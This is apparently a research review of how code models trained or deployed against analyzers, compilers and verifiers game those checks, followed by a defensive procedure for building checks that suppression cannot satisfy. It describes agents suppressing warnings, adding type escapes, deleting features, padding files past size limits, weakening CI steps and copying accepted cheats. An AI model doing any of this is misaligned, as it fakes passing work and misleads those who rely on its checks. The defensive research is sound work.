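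The final models did much better on the analyzer's checks. Training on assertions alone raised the share of tests containing an assertion from roughly 70 percent to 92.8 percent. But the same analyzer selected the fine-tuning examples, supplied the reward and graded the results. The study left compiling and running the tests to other research, so a test with a trivial assertion would have counted as a success.

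Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) met a similar problem with Java in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. Their reward combined the Java compiler with checks from tools such as the Java analyzer Error Prone. They expected a model rewarded only for passing these checks to "cheat", for instance by ending the program immediately. In their example, a model trained with only compiler feedback had to add three numbers and print "bust" or "win". Its program passed every static check but was nonsense.

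When Jain and colleagues rewarded a small model only for compilation, the share of its programs that compiled at the first attempt rose from 60.7 to 72.4 percent, but the share that solved the problem fell from 4.5 to 3.6 percent. They then added a discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish generated programs from human solutions, and also rewarded the first model when the discriminator classified its programs as human. With both rewards, 71.8 percent of programs compiled and 5.1 percent solved the problem.

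*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) guards against empty programs by comparing each program with what the model wrote before training. The program loses reward if its length or its syntax tree, the structure a parser extracts from code, changes too much. This penalizes deletion but would hardly affect suppression, because a short comment adds little length and syntax trees usually leave comments out.

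### Small runs in Rust, OCaml and Clojure

Developers who train models on compiler and lint feedback have described other kinds of gaming, often in more detail than the academic papers. Their runs are small and lack control groups, so their accounts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The clearest account is nilenso's *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO*. The software company trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave partial credit for type-checking, compiling and passing tests. Before the model learned anything useful, it found several shortcuts:

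- One run collapsed into endless comment markers, `(* BEGIN *)` and `(* END *)`.
- Another produced apologies and other ordinary prose instead of code.
- A bug in the reward gave partial credit to badly formatted code blocks, and the model filled its answers with them.
- The model often settled for code that reliably earned partial credit over riskier attempts at a correct solution.

After nilenso repaired the reward, about seven in ten programs compiled, up from two in ten. Many of the new programs compiled but failed their tests. One published example is meant to show the trained model's better style. In it, the original model's code builds each currency pair's name from the input, while the trained model's code labels every exchange rate "USD-EUR". This may be an ordinary mistake, but it is also the kind of code a type checker would accept.

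The trained model used `failwith` stubs less than the original model did, probably because a stub fails the tests. In OCaml, `failwith` raises an error, but the compiler accepts it in place of any value, so it is an easy way to satisfy the type checker.

Oxen.ai's *Training a Rust 1.5B Coder LM with Reinforcement Learning (GRPO)* (2025) gave a model one point each for code that compiled, passed Rust's linter Clippy and passed tests. The model wrote the tests itself, in the same response as the code. To prevent obvious cheating, the script also gave points for code that wasn't empty and for tests that contained assertions. The share of programs that compiled rose from 61 to 80 percent, and the share that passed their own tests rose from 22 to 37 percent. The higher test pass rate could reflect better code, easier tests or both.

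Rust programmers can suppress a Clippy warning with an `allow` attribute, but this model had little reason to do so. The script awarded the Clippy point whenever the command ended without an error code. Most Clippy warnings don't cause one by default, so the model could earn the point with warnings still in the report. Anyone who builds an analyzer reward should test the script on a file with known warnings before training, because otherwise the warnings may have no effect on the reward.

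In *Trained Qwen to Write Clojure Better Than GPT-5.4 (Kinda)*, Balić (2026) based 20 percent of the reward on the linter clj-kondo, 60 percent on tests, and the rest on whether the code had valid syntax and loaded without an error. After fine-tuning on examples, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 37.8 percent of 111 test problems on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised this to 48.6 percent, while an earlier run that rewarded only complete success reached 42.3 percent.

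With 16 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 72.1 percent of the problems, while the model trained with partial credit solved 64.0 percent, about nine fewer. A 30-billion-parameter model solved about five fewer with partial credit. A trainer who looks only at first attempts would miss this loss. Balić concludes that the graded reward made the model more consistent but left it with fewer ways to solve a problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the linter's share of the reward caused the loss, though the loss resembles the collapse onto a few rewarded outputs described in the previous section.

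### Verifiers, where suppression has a close equivalent

The closest thing to an experiment with penalized suppression comes from formal verification. In a language such as Dafny, a programmer writes a specification of what the program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every input. The programmer can also write an assumption, which the verifier accepts without proof. An assumption can therefore hide a failed proof, much as a suppression comment hides a warning. Some verifiers also accept directives that exclude part of a program from verification, much like an exclusion in an analyzer's configuration file.

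Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models of up to 35 billion parameters against two verifiers, Dafny and Nagini, the second of which checks Python. Every submission also went through an audit, which compared the specification with the original and searched for new assumptions and exclusions. The score was

score = share of proof steps completed − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the program assumes or excludes what it should prove) + 2 (if the whole program passes honestly)

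These weights put the possible outcomes in a strict order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | 2 to 3 |
| Partial, honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on a new assumption or exclusion | −2 or less |

An agent that can't complete a proof therefore scores higher by submitting its incomplete work than by cheating. The number of required proof steps is also fixed before the agent starts, so it can't raise its score by setting itself easier steps.

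The models still learned well under these penalties. On new DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof, the share of fully verified programs rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. Otherwise identical training with a simple pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0 percent. This comparison shows the value of partial credit more than that of the audit, because it did not test removing only the penalties.

The method can't be copied directly to warnings. An agent in this set-up never has a good reason to add an assumption, although the audit allows those that the task's author wrote. An analyzer is sometimes wrong, and suppressing the warning is then correct. But the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot under a reward that scores the equivalent of suppression below giving up.

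*SpecRL* (2026) uses a blunter rule for models that write specifications. It gives no reward to any answer that contains an assumption, changes the original program or adds a trivial guarantee such as `ensures true`, which holds for every program. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could receive more reward than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might need many updates to stop writing empty ones.

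Blocking assumptions doesn't prevent all reward hacking. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), some tasks had specifications so weak that a function returning a constant satisfied them, and the model learned to write such functions. Other tasks accidentally included a helper function that contained the answer, so the model could return its result. Partial credit for code that compiled also drew the model toward standard templates that compiled but proved nothing. The verifier worked correctly in all these cases, and the proposed remedy was to filter the training tasks.

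The table compares the experiments on analyzers, linters and compilers, with the audited verifier in the last row. "By default" means the tool obeys suppressions unless the training script prevents it.

| Study | Analyzer | Could the model suppress warnings? | Did anyone count suppressions? | Gaming observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | mypy and their own security analyzer | mypy: by default; security analyzer: no suppression comment described | No | Empty programs and bare comments under a quality-only reward |
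| Le and colleagues | REAL's analyzer | No suppression comment described | No | None described; training reward rose, but independent scores were lower than with FALCON at both sizes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Pylint | By default | No | None reported for the Pylint reward |
| *SecureCodeRL* | Bandit | By default | No | None reported; programs that didn't parse counted as clean |
| Steenhoek and colleagues | Their own analyzer for unit tests | No suppression comment described | No | Empty tests, repeated assertions and comments |
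| Jain and colleagues | Java compiler and Error Prone | Error Prone: by default; compiler errors: no | No | Nonsense that passed every static check |
| nilenso | OCaml compiler | Type errors: not by comment | No | Comment markers, prose, malformed code blocks, settling for partial credit |
| *Training a Rust 1.5B Coder LM with Reinforcement Learning (GRPO)* | Rust compiler and Clippy | Clippy: by default, with little reason to | No | None reported; the script included checks against empty code and tests without assertions |
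| Balić | clj-kondo | By default | No | None reported; fewer problems solved in 16 attempts |
| Ma and colleagues | Dafny and Nagini verifiers | Yes, by assumption or exclusion, at a heavy penalty | The audit checked every submission for them | The reward ranked cheating below not answering |

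## What coding agents do when asked to clear findings

Coding agents often clear a finding by deleting the code that caused it, but they do so much less when the checker also reports the deletion. How often they use suppression comments is far less certain. The only direct count seems to come from a system whose instructions called for suppressions. Studies of agents' everyday commits have counted the warnings that disappeared but have not separated repairs from suppressions.

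Most of the models in these studies are released products, and no one trained them on an analyzer reward for the studies. Their behavior is therefore evidence of what a model may already do before such training.

### Repairs and deleted features

For *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) prepared 30 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), each adding a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for instance by printing to the console from service code or by making the data layer depend on a web page's code.

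Three models of different sizes, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups:

- **Alone.** The agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems the change introduced.
- **With findings.** CodeAssure, a commercial checker, gave the agent the location of each violation it found and the goal of the repair. The agent could make a second attempt if findings remained.
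- **With findings and a deletion check.** The checker also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added.

A separate scorer then checked the final code for the planted defect. A run counted as a repair if the defect was gone and every new file (apart from tests) still contained code. If the defect was gone but one of those files was missing or empty, the run counted as a removed feature. The agents could not compile code or run tests, so Wynter later built the repaired versions and looked for features missing from files that still existed. The last column of the table gives the repairs that passed this stricter check.

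| Model and set-up (125 runs each) | Defect gone | Feature removed | Repaired | Repaired, passing the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 48 | 13 | 35 | 32 |
| Haiku, findings | 108 | 19 | 89 | 67 |
| Haiku, findings and deletion check | 114 | 7 | 107 | 86 |
| Sonnet alone | 90 | 31 | 59 | 57 |
| Sonnet, findings | 121 | 29 | 92 | 87 |
| Sonnet, findings and deletion check | 120 | 2 | 118 | 113 |
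| Fable alone | 100 | 44 | 56 | 56 |
| Fable, findings | 125 | 17 | 108 | 106 |
| Fable, findings and deletion check | 125 | 0 | 125 | 116 |

Which model looks better depends on what counts as success. If removing the defect by any means counts, Fable working alone succeeds in 100 runs and Sonnet working alone in 90. That makes Fable look clearly better, but 44 of its 100 successes were deletions. If only repairs count, Sonnet leads by 59 runs to 56, a difference too small to show that it is better at repairs.

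The same score would also hide the benefit of the deletion check. With Sonnet, the check cut removals from 29 to 2, but the defect was gone in one fewer run. A trainer using this score as a reward would see no reason to add the check.

When given findings without the deletion check, Fable removed far fewer features than it did alone, Sonnet removed about as many, and Haiku removed more. If a trainer started from these models and rewarded deletions and repairs equally, the formula for training with a drift penalty implies that deletions would keep their starting share of the rewarded outputs. In the runs with findings only, that share was 18 percent for Haiku, 24 percent for Sonnet and 14 percent for Fable. These figures are rough because they average over easy and hard defects.

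Fable's repair rate varied widely by type of defect. Working alone on defects that were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers had not been updated, it made the repair in 14 of 15 runs. On violations of architecture rules, it made the repair in 13 of 45 runs and removed the feature in 24. This fits the forecast that models will evade the warnings they rarely fix. But the architecture defects were also the easiest to delete, because they were usually in a file that the pull request had added.

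Agents also deleted working code. Working alone on the five correct pull requests, Fable removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs and made unnecessary edits in the other 20. Sonnet edited the code in all 25 of its runs. None of the models changed anything when the checker reported no findings, but their instructions were also narrower, asking them only to fix findings.

An agent can also fix only what a finding reports. In one pull request, a function had a new required argument that four callers did not supply. The checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, which left three broken calls and a clean report. Without the checker, it fixed the whole defect every time.

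### What the deletion check missed

The deletion check detected missing files, but not features removed from within a file. Of the 851 runs scored as repairs, 21 Python runs had deleted the new behavior but kept the file. The 851 include some runs from a comparison with GitHub Copilot's reviews. The 21 runs came from two pull requests in which the code that describes data imported from the service layer, violating a layering rule. The import supported a validator, which checks incoming values. The agents cleared the finding by removing the validator, which eliminated the violation.

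Eight of the 21 occurred with the deletion check on. In another run, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the check did not cover either. A training set-up would therefore need to check for missing functions as well as missing files.

Preventing deletion sometimes led to rewrites that did not compile. Fable produced nine of these in one project, so under the stricter score the check's benefit for Fable was only 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The benefit was 15 points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Access to a compiler might have prevented many of the broken rewrites. The check also raised the average cost of a run by 13 to 42 percent, partly because more runs needed a second attempt.

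Wynter works for CodeAssure Labs, the company that sells the checker, and both main results favor the product. The same team wrote the checker and the scorer, and gave the checker the kinds of rule that the planted defects broke. To guard against bias, the team kept the checker out of the scoring, wrote the defects and scoring rules before any agent ran, and made the outcome of every run public. The set of pull requests is small, though, and five runs on the same pull request are not independent tests.

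### Suppression in Wynter's runs

Wynter doesn't mention suppression comments or say whether CodeAssure supports them. The project's rule files were read-only, so an agent could not switch off a rule there. A suppression comment would not have counted as a repair, because the scorer checked for the defect itself.

Disagreements between the two tools are a rough test for suppression. If an agent had successfully suppressed a finding, the checker would have reported the defect gone while the scorer still detected it. The tools disagreed in this way in 24 of the 748 runs that Wynter compared. Gaps in the checker's rules explain 14 of these, and the pull request with four broken calls explains another four. Wynter was still investigating the remaining six, which were Haiku runs on two Rust pull requests. If the other explanations are right, successful suppression was rare or absent. But half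 of the runs came from agents working alone, which had no findings to suppress.

Searching the agents' edits would settle the question, but Wynter offers them only under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can recompute the statistics but can't freely search the edits for comments.

The result may not apply to ordinary analyzers. In their standard configurations, nine free tools, including Pylint, ESLint and SonarQube, together detected 8 of the 31 defects. Agents' training data probably includes many examples of how to silence Pylint and few or none of how to silence CodeAssure.

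### A direct count of suppression comments

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) gives the clearest figures on suppression comments. The system uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents to introduce TypeScript's type checker into old JavaScript projects. The agents add type annotations in comments. A script compares the compiled JavaScript before and after each edit and alerts the agent if the code that runs has changed.

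When an agent can't clear an error without changing behavior, its instructions are to add `@ts-expect-error`, a comment that silences the error on the next line. The agent marks real bugs for human review and adds a neutral explanation when the code is valid but hard to describe with types. Under this rule, an agent working on `my_inc` would have to suppress the warning, because adding a check for `None` would change the program's behavior.

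| Project | Type errors at the start | Suppressions judged necessary | Avoidable suppressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 570 | 327 | 26 |
| B | 63 | 56 | 0 |
| Total | 633 | 383 | 26 |

The agents wrote an average of 409 suppressions for 633 errors over three runs, so they probably suppressed more than half of the errors. The paper reports that the system resolved all 633. The type checker did stop reporting them, but its report doesn't show that any were suppressed.

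The high count mostly reflects the instructions. *AgenticTyper* prohibits changes in behavior, and *CodeCureAgent* calls for suppressing warnings it classifies as false, so neither system can show how often an agent would choose suppression on its own. The 26 avoidable comments are more informative about the model. In some cases, the agent silenced an error at several places that used faulty code instead of dealing with it at its source. The 7% misuse rate is fairly low, which suggests that an agent with a clear rule about when to suppress will mostly follow it. The evidence comes from two private projects and one model.

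### `any` in TypeScript pull requests

Agents' use of type escapes in everyday work is better documented. Lee and colleagues studied 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript code. Agent pull requests added an average of 2.16 uses of `any`, compared with 0.24 for human ones.

The ninefold ratio makes the difference sound more uniform than it was. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, which is conventionally small. This figure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values:

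(2.16 − 0.24) / spread = 0.32, so spread ≈ 6

A count can't fall below zero, so a spread of 6 around averages of 2.16 and 0.24 means the counts were very uneven. Most pull requests probably added few or no uses of `any`, and a small number added many. A reviewer who opened one agent pull request at random might well see nothing unusual.

OpenAI Codex came close to Cursor's ratio, adding 2.34 uses of `any` for each one it removed. Devin added the most in total, but it had also opened the most pull requests.

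Different tasks may explain part of the gap between agents and people. Lee and colleagues did not match the two groups by task, and the averages are per pull request, not adjusted for length. Agents also used more of TypeScript's advanced type features, both safe and unsafe, averaging 5.50 to 6.74 kinds per pull request, compared with 2.66 for people. Longer changes or more type-heavy tasks would produce that pattern even if agents had no preference for escapes. Users' instructions to the agents, which the study did not examine, could matter too.

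Lee and colleagues also did not check whether each `any` replaced a type error. They expected agents to use type escapes to get past checks, and the counts are consistent with that. But an agent might also write `any` in new code before the type checker has reported anything. The study shows that agents often write type escapes, which raises the starting rate for this way of getting past checks, but it does not show that they write them to clear warnings.

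### Warnings that disappear from agents' commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied agents' commits on a much larger scale, covering 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 repositories. They ran Pylint, ESLint and the security analyzer Semgrep on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a warning as fixed if it was present before and absent afterward, so their method treats a suppressed warning as a fixed one.

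By this measure, the assistants fixed 439,817 code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. They introduced more correctness and security problems than they fixed. By default, Pylint and ESLint leave out warnings that comments suppress, and Liu and colleagues don't describe changing this. If 1.6 percent of the code smells counted as fixed were suppressed instead, the net reduction would disappear. Suppressions could also lower the count of introduced problems, since a problem wouldn't be counted if the assistant introduced it and suppressed its warning in the same commit.

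Overly broad exception handlers were the most common problem the assistants introduced, with 41,374 cases. The assistants left at least these cases visible to the analyzer, although models seem likely to suppress this warning.

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used SonarQube to check 1,210 merged, agent-written bug fixes for new problems. About 16 percent of the fixes introduced at least one. The study counted reported issues but not suppressions, so the other 84 percent may all be clean, or some may contain a `//NOSONAR` comment or its Python equivalent. It also had no human comparison group.

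Reading the changes is a more promising method. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) selected 100 cases in which agents' commits had removed many Pylint or Bandit warnings. Two of the researchers read each change and labeled the main reason the warnings had disappeared, such as a direct fix, a restructuring, or the code being deleted or moved elsewhere. They agreed well on the labels before discussing them (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

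Anyone with access to agents' commits could count suppressions the same way, but they would need a random sample. Almukhtar and colleagues chose the commits with the largest reductions to find typical operations, so their cases can't show how common each reason is.

The study's results also suggest that open-source projects put limited pressure on agents to produce clean reports. Projects merged 322 of the 438 agent pull requests studied, including 129 that introduced new Pylint warnings. Agents may behave differently where warnings block a merge, or in training, where every warning can reduce the reward.

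### Weakened build checks

An agent that can edit the build can get a passing result without addressing the warning. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, some agents respond to a failed automatic check by removing tests, skipping the lint step or adding `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command succeed even when the tests fail. The guide gives no counts, so it is evidence that this happens but not that it is common.

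GitHub advises reviewers to look at workflow files, test settings and build scripts before reading any program code. It tells them to check whether the change lowers a coverage threshold, removes or skips a test, stops a check from running on pull requests, or adds a condition to a step, and to require an explicit justification for any of these. A reviewer following this checklist would catch a deleted lint step, but the checklist doesn't mention suppression comments or type escapes in the source code.

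Agents seem to edit build files fairly rarely. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) covers 8,031 agent pull requests that changed configuration files in a common format. Build and deployment files made up 3.25 percent of the agents' changes overall, 4.83 percent for Devin and 2.01 percent for Codex. Builds succeeded about as often after these edits as after others, roughly three times in four, but significantly more often for three of the agents. Those agents may have repaired broken workflows, but removing a failing check would also raise the success rate.

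Few projects tell their agents not to weaken checks. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files for agents in popular GitHub repositories. About half of the repositories with such files have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Among files with rules on writing tests, only 4.9 percent prohibit weakening a test to make it pass. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the rules, and it often disagreed with a human reviewer about a rule's subject. They suggest that many projects tell their agents to pass the checks without telling them how.

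### Agents that copy accepted cheats

Existing suppression comments in a repository may lead an agent to add more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides indirect evidence from 17 experiments on programming tasks with a faulty test. None of the experiments involved an analyzer or tested suppressions.

One expected answer in each task was wrong, so a correct program always failed a test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs, and if an agent could not complete the task, it was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually labeled to show whether each one had been accepted.

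Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the label on identical cheats. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was included saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

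Two explanations fit these results. The agent may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain the effect of the label. Even a rejected cheat shows the agent a working method, which would explain why agents copy those too. Existing suppression comments could have both effects, since they show the exact syntax and their presence implies that the project accepted them.

The comparison with Vaid's tests is limited because Vaid's instructions prohibited the cheat, while suppression is often allowed. Warnings also usually have a real fix, but no honest program could pass Vaid's tests. Finally, suppression comments are so well known that a model may learn little from seeing another one.

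Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the prompt stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence in the prompt cheated in 4 of 68. A training prompt stating that a clean report counts as success could similarly raise a model's starting rate of suppression. A trainer can easily test this by sampling the same tasks with and without that statement, and with and without existing suppressions in the code.

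The copying weakened when a new agent took over. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, and Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set.

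### What these habits reveal about training

The companies that made these models have not published the rewards they used, so the cause of these habits is unknown. A model may have learned to write `any` from human code, or from training that rewarded programs for compiling. It may have learned to delete files because doing so earned reward during training, or it may interpret "fix any problems" literally. Product instructions that users never see could also contribute.

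Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's runs where an accepted cheat was visible, while Claude Fable 5.1, from the same company, removed features in 35 percent of Wynter's runs without a checker. Training may explain the difference, but so may the instructions. Vaid gave the agents an explicit prohibition and an approved way to give up. Wynter's agents had to fix the problems and push the result, and the description of their instructions includes no way to report that they couldn't make a repair.

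The evidence is more useful for estimating how a model would behave at the start of training. Anyone who trains one of these models on an analyzer reward can expect deletions and type escapes in the first samples, at rates that depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of warning. To investigate whether an analyzer reward produced these habits, a company with saved versions of a model from before and after reward training could run both on the same pull requests with the same instructions.

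## Building a check that suppression cannot satisfy

A trainer can stop suppression comments, exclusions and baseline entries from earning reward, mostly by running the analyzer with different options. Type escapes and deleted code need separate checks, which are fairly easy to write but raise some false alarms. No analyzer setting will reliably catch a rewrite that moves the fault where the analyzer can't detect it, so the trainer has to rely on tests for those cases.

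The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take the configuration and the baseline from a copy that the model cannot write to.
2. Switch off suppressions with the analyzer's own option, or remove them from a copy of the code if it has no such option.
3. Parse the code for new type escapes.
4. Compare the warnings before and after the change, by kind and place.
5. Check that the flagged functions still exist and still do some work.
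6. Run the unit tests.
7. Run a second analyzer that plays no part in the reward.

The first two steps make up the strict run, which ignores suppressions and uses settings the model can't change. The other five check for what that run misses.

### Protected configuration

The simplest protection is to bring only the source files that the model changed into a clean copy of the original repository, leaving out any configuration files it edited or added. The analyzer and its plug-ins should also come from outside the repository, at a fixed version.

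Most analyzers accept a path to a configuration file, but the named file doesn't always replace the project's own settings. According to the *Full Listing of Options and Their Descriptions* for flake8, a Python linter, `--config` makes flake8 read only the named file, and `--isolated` makes it ignore all configuration files. With `--append-config`, flake8 reads the named file in addition to the project's, so the project's exclusions still apply unless the named file overrides them.

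Bandit has a similar problem. According to Bandit's *Configuration*, a file named `.bandit` in the project can supply command-line arguments, including paths to exclude and tests to skip. A trainer can pass a protected settings file with `-c`, but Bandit may still apply `.bandit` alongside it, so the script should delete any `.bandit` file or name a protected one with `--ini`.

ESLint's *Command Line Interface Reference* lists `--suppressions-location`, which can point to a protected copy of the baseline. Adding `--pass-on-unpruned-suppressions` stops ESLint from exiting with an error when a real fix leaves a baseline entry unused.

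An analyzer may also skip files because of built-in limits. By default, Semgrep ignores any file larger than 1,000,000 bytes, stops running a rule on a file after five seconds, and skips the file after three timeouts, according to its *CLI reference*. A model could get a clean report by padding its program with a megabyte of data. The option `--max-target-bytes=0` removes the size limit. Removing the time limit could stall training, so it is better to count a timeout as a failed check.

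The script should also compare the files analyzed with the files changed. This catches any changed file the analyzer skipped, including one marked "generated", but it won't catch a skipped block inside a file.

Protected settings discard legitimate changes too. If a task adds a library that has no type information, the right answer may include an exclusion for it, but the strict run will still report the warning.

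### Options that ignore or report suppressions

Five of the eight analyzers below have an option to ignore suppressions. The other three, Pylint, mypy and SpotBugs, seem to have none.

| Analyzer | Ignore suppressions | Report useless suppressions | Use protected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | None; blank the comments | `--enable=useless-suppression` | `--rcfile` |
| mypy | None; blank the comments | `--warn-unused-ignores` | `--config-file` |
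| Ruff | `--ignore-noqa`, perhaps not for every form | `--extend-select RUF100` | `--config` |
| flake8 | `--disable-noqa` | None built in; the plug-in flake8-noqa | `--config` |
| Bandit | `--ignore-nosec` | None | `-c` and `--ini` |
| ESLint | `--no-inline-config` | `--report-unused-disable-directives` | `-c` |
| Semgrep | `--disable-nosem` | None | `--config` |
| SpotBugs | None; remove the annotations before compiling | `UselessSuppressionDetector` | `-exclude` and `-excludeBugs`, with protected files |

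ESLint, Ruff and mypy can report useless suppressions, as Pylint can, and openSUSE's package notes for SpotBugs record the addition of a detector for useless annotations. JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* describes an equivalent check in the company's programming tools, but a developer can suppress that check with a comment. According to Pylint's *useless-suppression / I0021*, Pylint's check won't make a run fail, even when it is switched on, unless the command also includes `--fail-on=I0021`.

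Unlike the options in the second column, these reports find comments that hide nothing, which a model might add before it knows whether there will be a warning. Such a comment doesn't increase the reward under a strict run, but it could hide a real warning later. The reports need a separate run with suppressions switched on, because an analyzer that ignores the comments can't test whether they hide anything. Astral's *unused-noqa (RUF100)* explains that Ruff's check also skips any rule code it doesn't recognize, in case the code belongs to another tool.

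Ruff needs the most care because it has so many kinds of suppression comment. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* describes `# noqa` for a line, `# ruff: noqa` and `# flake8: noqa` for a file, and newer forms such as `# ruff: ignore[F401]`, `# ruff: file-ignore[F401]` and a `disable` comment that covers a block. TheCoatlessProfessor, in *ruff cheatsheet*, uses `--ignore-noqa` to bring back a hidden warning about an unused import. But Ruff's help text for the option mentions only `# noqa` comments, so a trainer should test whether it covers the newer forms:

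```python
import os  # noqa: F401
import re  # ruff: ignore[F401]
```

The file uses neither import, so a strict run should give two warnings. If it reports only `os`, the option doesn't cover the newer comment. A small file like this is worth keeping for every form of suppression in every analyzer, and worth rechecking after each upgrade.

The other options have their own complications:

- **flake8.** `--disable-noqa` also restores the warnings in files marked `# flake8: noqa`, according to Flake8's *Selecting and Ignoring Violations*. But the documentation of flake8-noqa notes that some plug-ins process these comments themselves, so each plug-in needs its own test.
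- **ESLint.** `--no-inline-config` disables every comment that changes ESLint's settings, including `/* global foo */`, which declares that `foo` is defined elsewhere. Without that comment, ESLint may report `foo` as undefined. Moving such declarations into the protected configuration avoids the false alarm.
- **Semgrep.** On the company's hosted platform, a suppressed finding still exists but has the status "Ignored" (Semgrep). A script that reads results from the platform should include findings with that status.

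### Removing suppressions from a copy

For mypy and Pylint, the script has to remove the comments before the analysis. Searching for each known form is risky, since one missed spelling is enough for a model to exploit. It is safer to blank out every comment in a temporary copy:

```python
import io
import tokenize

def blank_comments(source: str) -> str:
    lines = list(io.StringIO(source))
    reader = io.StringIO(source).readline
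    for token in tokenize.generate_tokens(reader):
        if token.type == tokenize.COMMENT:
            row, start = token.start
            end = token.end[1]
            filler = ("# " + "x" * (end - start))[:end - start]
            line = lines[row - 1]
            lines[row - 1] = line[:start] + filler + line[end:]
    return "".join(lines)
```

The function uses Python's tokenizer, so it doesn't change a `#` inside a string. It keeps each comment's length the same to prevent false changes in warnings about long lines or layout. The function also removes mypy's whole-file comment, `# mypy: ignore-errors`, which would otherwise override the protected configuration.

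Blanking comments has two side effects. Mypy loses the type information that old Python code sometimes declares in comments, such as `# type: int`. Rules that check the comments themselves, such as Pylint's warning about leftover TODO notes, stop working and must be run on the original file instead.

Blanking is also safer for training than the list of hidden warnings that Hu and colleagues got from Pylint, because a comment in the file may be able to turn off that list too.

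SpotBugs reads compiled Java, so the script has to delete the official suppression annotation and any custom ones from the source, then recompile. Debian's manual page for FindBugs lists `-omitVisitors`, which leaves out named detectors. Using it to omit `NoteSuppressedWarnings` might be a shortcut, if that makes SpotBugs disregard the annotations. Testing it first on a class with a known warning would show whether it works.

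Running the analyzer with suppressions turned off brings back false positives along with true warnings. The output doesn't show which are which, so the reward has to allow for some justified suppressions.

### New type escapes

A strict run of mypy accepts `Any` and `cast` as readily as an ordinary run does. The script therefore has to parse the old and new versions of each file and list what the change added:

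- annotations that contain `Any`;
- calls to `cast`;
- functions that lost their annotations;
- the decorator `@no_type_check`, which tells mypy to skip a function.

It must also follow imports, because `from typing import Any as Number` gives `Any` an innocent name.

To check whether a new escape cleared a warning, the script can reverse it in a temporary copy of the code and run mypy again. It can replace `cast(int, x)` with `x`, which doesn't change how the program runs, or put back the annotation that `Any` replaced. In the `cast` version of `my_inc`, removing the cast restores `x + 1`, and the `operator` warning returns. If no warning returns, the escape was probably harmless, though it may still weaken later checks.

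This method works less well on a program written from scratch, which has no earlier annotations to restore. It also misses an alias for `Any` defined in another file. mypy's `--any-exprs-report` option helps with the alias because it counts the expressions of type `Any` in each module, wherever the type came from. A sharp rise in that count after a change is a reason to read the code, but adding a library without type information can also cause one.

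### Comparing the warnings

Both versions of the code need a strict run. If the trainer uses an ordinary run before the change and a strict run after it, every old suppression in the repository will count against the model.

Let C be the warnings that the ordinary run reported before the change but not after it. These are the warnings the model appears to have cleared. Let B be the warnings from the strict run before the change, and A those from the strict run after it. Then

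hidden = C ∩ A

repaired, escaped or deleted = C − A

new = A − B

The first set contains the warnings that suppressions, exclusions or baseline entries hid. The second mixes real fixes with type escapes, deletions and other evasions, which the remaining checks are meant to separate. The third contains warnings that the change introduced, whether or not the model suppressed them.

Matching warnings between versions of a file is hard because an edit near the top can change the line number of all the code below it. Hu and colleagues call accurate tracking of warnings a research problem in its own right. For a single change, a reasonable method is to match the file, the kind of warning, the enclosing function and the text of the flagged line without its comment. If a model moves faulty code to another file, this method will record one warning as gone and another as new. Checking for the same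 kind and text across files catches most of these moves.

Semgrep's `--baseline-commit` option shows only findings that were absent from an earlier commit. It won't show a warning that the model suppressed instead of fixing, because that warning was already in the earlier commit.

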